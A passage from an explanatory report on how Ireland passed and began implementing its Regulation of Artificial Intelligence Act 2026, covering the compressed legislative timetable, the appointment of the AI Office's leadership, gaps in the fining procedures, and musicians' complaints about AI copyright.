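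"Subordinate" overstates the legal position, since the office is a separate body and the Minister cannot direct it on fines. Murphy's point about its purpose is better supported, since section 9 gives the office the job of promoting innovation as well as coordinating. The government was open about this. When the Bill was published, Smyth described the future office as a "world-class focal point for AI regulation, innovation, and expertise". Even after the amendments, the signed Act contains the most disputed control, the Minister's power to give the office directions.

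### Was the hurry necessary?

Burke had asked for "swift passage" when he announced the Bill. Besides the August deadline, he and Smyth pointed to Ireland's presidency of the Council of the EU, which began on 1 July and involves chairing meetings of national ministers for six months. Smyth argued that meeting Ireland's obligations would strengthen its position as a centre for digital regulation. Missing another deadline under the EU's main AI law while chairing the Council would have been embarrassing. The practical deadline was earlier than 2 August, because the Dáil usually rises for the summer in mid-July.

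These are good reasons for passing the Bill before the summer break, but weaker reasons for limiting its Committee, Report and Final Stages to two hours in total. The government had planned only one item of ordinary government business for the next day, Wednesday 1 July, which was up to 2 hours and 25 minutes of statements on the EU presidency. Those statements required no decision. The Dáil could have continued with the Bill that Wednesday, though the Seanad would then have had to start a little later.

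Most of the delay came before the Bill was introduced. The government took 135 days to introduce it after publishing the General Scheme, and the Dáil then had 11 days to pass it. Some of the drafting time may have been hard to avoid, because EU negotiators agreed the Digital Omnibus only on 7 May and it changed parts of the law that the Irish Bill had to fit. But the August deadline had been in the AI Act since 2024.

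The short timetable limited what members knew as well as how long they could speak. The Bill came out on a Friday, and the Second Stage debate was the following Wednesday. Lynch and Davis completed their digest on the Tuesday, without time to compare how other member states organise AI supervision in as much detail as they had planned. That comparison would have been useful because other countries could make different choices from the main ones in the Bill, a distributed model and an office under the enterprise department. Members also had no scrutiny report from the Enterprise Committee.

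### The Seanad and the President's signature

The Seanad took the Bill's Second Stage on 1 July, the day after the Dáil finished with it. The Bill then moved to Committee Stage, but on 2 July the House debated the Finance Bill and a Bill on the National Treasury Management Agency, and completed a criminal justice Bill (Seanad Éireann, 2026).

Under the Constitution, the President normally signs a Bill between the fifth and the seventh day after the Taoiseach presents it, unless the Seanad agrees to a government request for an earlier signature. On that timetable, a signature on 21 July means that the Taoiseach presented the Bill between 14 and 16 July, after the Seanad had completed it.

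President Connolly signed the Bill 12 days before the AI Act's general application date. The President cannot veto an ordinary Bill she disagrees with, but if she doubts that it is constitutional, she can consult the Council of State, her advisory body, and refer the Bill to the Supreme Court.

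## The Act in force, July to December 2026

### In force from 31 July, with two exceptions

The Bill became Act No. 31 of 2026 with the same text that the government had published in June. Deputies debated amendments on 30 June, but Matheson's *Irish Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 signed into law* (2026) says that none passed and calls this somewhat unusual.

Burke's department brought all ten Parts of the Act into operation on Friday 31 July through S.I. 403 of 2026. That was the last working day before the EU AI Act began to apply generally on Sunday 2 August. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 (Establishment Day) Order 2026* (2026), S.I. 404, established the AI Office of Ireland, also on 31 July. A third instrument updated the list of market surveillance authorities from the same date, according to McCann FitzGerald's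 *AI Act Round-Up* (2026).

The commencement order leaves out two paragraphs of section 78. In the Act as the Oireachtas passed it, these name the media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, and the Data Protection Commission. They are part of a definition that lists the eleven regulators that can send a case to an independent adjudicator for a fine, so for now only nine can. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment did not explain the exception in its notice of the order.

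The exception matters most for the Data Protection Commission, whose field under the AI Act includes law enforcement and border control. A breach in that field can lead to a compliance notice, and to prosecution if the recipient ignores it, but not to the Act's administrative fines. The commission can still impose fines under the GDPR if the same conduct involves misusing personal data. Burke can end the exception with another commencement order, without going back to the Oireachtas.

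On 5 August, five days after the Act came into operation, The Anglo-Celt's *Government announce Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2026) reported the ministers' June statements as if the Bill were new.

### A chief executive and a board

Burke and Smyth announced Paul Byrne as the office's first chief executive on 30 July, the day before the office was legally established. Section 24 allows the Minister to designate the first chief executive before the establishment day, and that person then takes up the post automatically for up to five years. The board will appoint later chief executives, with the Minister's consent.

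Byrne was previously executive director of education, innovation and artificial intelligence at the Medical Council, which regulates doctors. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *AI Office of Ireland established under the AI Regulation Bill 2026* (2026) also lists earlier posts at CORU, the regulator for health and social care professionals, and at the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, one of the authorities he now has to coordinate. He sits on a World Health Organization expert group on regulating AI in health. His career in regulation should reassure people who feared that the office would mainly promote the industry.

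Burke that day called the Act "landmark legislation", although the same announcement describes it as a "technical implementing measure". Smyth repeated her June argument about Ireland's standing in digital regulation and pointed out that many leading AI model providers have a base in the country. Byrne said he would work to let AI development flourish while protecting fundamental rights and public confidence.

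The department also overstated the office's role in its announcement. Section 9 of the Act requires the office to "promote and foster AI innovation and literacy", which the department changed to "Drive AI innovation and adoption". That wording is closer to the government's target for business use of AI than to anything in section 9. The difference matters because the Minister can direct the office's innovation work, but not its work coordinating the regulators, supporting their joint investigations or giving them access to expertise.

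On 5 August the ministers announced the seven members of the board. Mary Doyle, a former deputy secretary general in the civil service, chairs it. The other members, according to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Minister Burke approves appointment of members to Oifig IS na hÉireann Board*, are:

- Deirdre Ahern, a law professor at Trinity College Dublin
- Michelle Kearney, an official in the enterprise department
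- Siobhan Noble, chief data and AI officer at a financial services company
- Donal Rooney, an accountant and non-executive director of Enterprise Ireland and Oxfam Ireland
- Alessandra Sala, head of AI and data science at a digital media company
- Alan Smeaton, an emeritus professor of computing at Dublin City University

Ahern and Smeaton had both served on the government's AI Advisory Council. The board is strong on technology, law and administration. None of the published biographies mentions children's rights, which the Ombudsman for Children's Office had asked for, or workers' rights, which Rose Conway-Walsh had asked for. Doyle did, however, once hold senior posts in departments that covered children's health and education. The only balance section 12 requires is between men and women.

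Kearney's appointment is the most likely to bother the office's critics. She led the office's setup over the previous year, so she knows it better than anyone else on the board. But she still works for the department from which the office is supposed to be independent. The Act allows this, because section 18 bars the office's own staff from the board but not the department's.

The Act also relaxed the appointment rules for the first board. Under section 12, anyone the Minister designated before the section came into operation on 31 July did not need a recommendation from the Public Appointments Service. The department's announcement does not mention a recommendation. If Burke used the exemption, the safeguard the government offered against ministers choosing allies did not apply to the people who will set up the office. The first members' terms are limited to three or four years, so the normal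 process should start to fill seats by 2029.

### Was the office working by 2 August?

The government had promised a national AI office by 2 August 2026 and legally met that deadline two days early. It is less clear whether the office had started work by then. When ministers announced the board on 5 August, their announcement still said that the office "is expected to become operational on 2 August". Monday 3 August was a public holiday, so the first working day after the deadline was 4 August.

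Neither announcement gives a budget or staff numbers. ICCL, IHREC and the AI Committee had all argued that the office's effectiveness would depend on its resources. A chief executive and seven part-time board members cannot coordinate 15 authorities on their own.

There is also some doubt about whether the office can serve as Ireland's single point of contact, one of its main jobs. In June, TechCentral.ie pointed out that Article 70(2) of the AI Act requires a country's single point of contact to be a market surveillance authority. The Irish Act gives the office the role but no market of its own to supervise. Burke, who had the role before, was at least a competent authority under the 2025 regulations. A formal designation under those regulations would settle the matter. The office cannot investigate or fine anyone, though McCann FitzGerald calls it the effective "AI regulator" of Ireland.

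### What a fine still needs

The regulators have had rules to enforce since 2 August, even though the high-risk duties were postponed. The prohibitions apply, and so do most of the transparency duties in Article 50, such as the duty to tell people that they are dealing with a chatbot. McCann FitzGerald reports that the Commission published its final guidelines on Article 50 on 20 July, and that about 190 organisations had signed a code of practice on AI-generated content before the deadline.

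A regulator can use its fastest powers without an adjudicator. If an investigator reasonably suspects a prohibited practice, section 72 allows a notice that takes the product off the market. The notice takes effect as soon as the company receives it. The company has seven working days to appeal to the District Court, and the notice stays in force during the appeal unless the court suspends it. Section 71 provides a slower notice for transparency breaches, which takes effect only after the company has had 14 working days to appeal. Ignoring either notice is an offence punishable by up to six months in prison, a fine of up to €5,000, or both.

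A €5,000 fine is unlikely to deter a large company, and much of the Act's deterrent effect therefore depends on the fines linked to turnover. For most regulators, those fines require an adjudicator, and several steps must be completed under the Act before one can be in place.

| Step | Who takes it | Section |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regulations on who qualifies as an adjudicator | The Minister | 116 |
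| Nomination of candidates | The AI Office | 116 |
| Appointment of adjudicators | The Minister, who can refuse only candidates who do not meet the criteria or are not independent enough | 117 |
| Regulations on contract terms and daily pay | The Minister, with the consent of the Minister for Public Expenditure | 119 |
| A register of adjudicators | The AI Office | 120 |
| Rules for conducting cases (optional) | The AI Office | 93 |

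The three instruments that took effect on 31 July dealt with commencement, the establishment day and the designation of authorities, so they completed none of the steps above. The announcements of 30 July and 5 August do not name any adjudicators either.

Even with adjudicators in place, a fine would take months. The company has 30 working days to make written submissions to the adjudicator. If the adjudicator finds a breach and the regulator adopts the finding, the company has another 28 working days to appeal. If it does not appeal, the regulator can ask the High Court to confirm the fine once that period ends. These two periods alone come to almost 12 weeks if the company uses all its time.

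The arrangements for paying adjudicators may discourage smaller regulators from bringing cases. Under section 119, the regulator that brings a case pays the adjudicator a fixed rate for every working day from assignment to decision, so a six-month case means roughly 125 days' pay. Each side bears its own costs, and any fine goes to the Exchequer. A body such as the Commission for Railway Regulation would therefore have to fund a case from its own budget and could recover nothing. This may be justified to protect regulators' independence, since a regulator that kept the fines would have a reason to seek them. But the daily rate, which the Act leaves to regulations, could affect whether smaller regulators bring cases at all.

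Adjudicators also have less power over the State than over companies. Section 105 limits a fine on a public body to €1 million, whatever the breach. A low limit is defensible because taxpayers would ultimately pay the fine, but it means enforcement against public bodies will have to rely mainly on publicity and prohibition notices.

The first Irish fine could come from one of the two regulators that do not use this system. The Central Bank can act through its existing inquiry process. At the Competition and Consumer Protection Commission, a panel of at least three commission members decides, and a court must confirm the result. The commission's power to fine is narrow for now, because the infringements listed in section 134 cover Article 50 and a series of duties for high-risk systems, most of which do not apply until December 2027 or later. The list omits Article 5, which contains the prohibitions,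 even though the section on the size of fines refers to the band for prohibited practices. This looks like a drafting error that a proper Committee Stage might have caught.

### The legislation promised for the autumn

The Act was incomplete when it came into operation. In the notes to its announcement of 30 July, the department said that some requirements of the AI Act still needed national law, including changes arising from the Digital Omnibus, and that further legislation would follow in the autumn. It did not name a Bill or list the requirements.

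Some gap between the Act and the omnibus was unavoidable, because the omnibus entered into force six days after the President signed the Act. Any new legislation would most likely address procedures that the omnibus changed, such as how an Irish regulator asks the Commission's AI Office to take up a case and how the fundamental rights bodies obtain companies' documents.

Irish regulators can probably already enforce the ban on "nudifier" apps, in force since 2 December, because their powers cover any breach of Article 5 and the omnibus added the ban to that article. However, the Irish Act defines the AI Act by its 2024 title without mentioning later amendments, so a company might argue that regulators can enforce only the original prohibitions. The argument seems weak, because an amended regulation is still the same regulation, but one line in a new Bill would rule it out.

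The government's spring programme is a reason to be cautious about the promised date. The joint Bill on AI and non-personal data was one of 38 pieces of legislation with priority for the summer term, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Eye on the law*, but only the part on AI appeared.

The data half therefore needs separate legislation, which the department's July note on the autumn work did not mention.

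### Musicians and the "light touch" complaint

In mid-July, before the Act came into operation, the Dáil unanimously adopted a Sinn Féin copyright motion on protecting artists' work from unlicensed use by AI companies. Hot Press' *Motion to protect copyright of Irish artists* quotes the party's Aengus Ó Snodaigh, who called the present "the greatest art heist in history". It also cites figures from the streaming service Deezer, which was receiving 75,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in April, about 44% of its uploads.

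A motion of this kind records the Dáil's opinion but does not change the law. In *Music creator organisations welcome Dáil support for stronger AI copyright protections*, the Irish songwriters' rights body IMRO and two other groups that supported the motion asked ministers to use Ireland's presidency of the Council of the EU to put creators' rights at the centre of European policy on AI and copyright.

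The complaint sharpened in November, when music industry witnesses told an Oireachtas committee that people abroad see Ireland as soft on AI because its economy relies on technology companies. The Irish Times' *Ireland seen as light touch on AI regulation* (2026) reported on 24 November that the committee would question the Department of Enterprise about this. James Geoghegan, the Fine Gael deputy who was vice-chair of the AI Committee in June, described one spokesman's remarks as "fairly charged".

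Ireland's record partly supports the witnesses. The State set its penalties almost a year late, and when the Act came into operation, two important regulators could not use its main procedure for imposing fines. Ministers also tend to mention the companies based in Ireland when they talk about regulating them. But the Act adopts the EU's maximum fines for companies in full, and its most serious offences carry up to five years in prison. Four months is too short to judge how willing Irish regulators are to use these powers.

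Irish enforcement can do little about musicians' main grievance, which is that developers train models on recordings and songs without permission or payment. The Commission enforces the AI Act's copyright duties, and has had the power to do so since 2 August. Even strict Irish regulation of chatbots and deepfakes would not affect how a model's developer obtained its training data. The department has more influence over that through the Council presidency, which ends on 31 December, than through the AI Office of Ireland.
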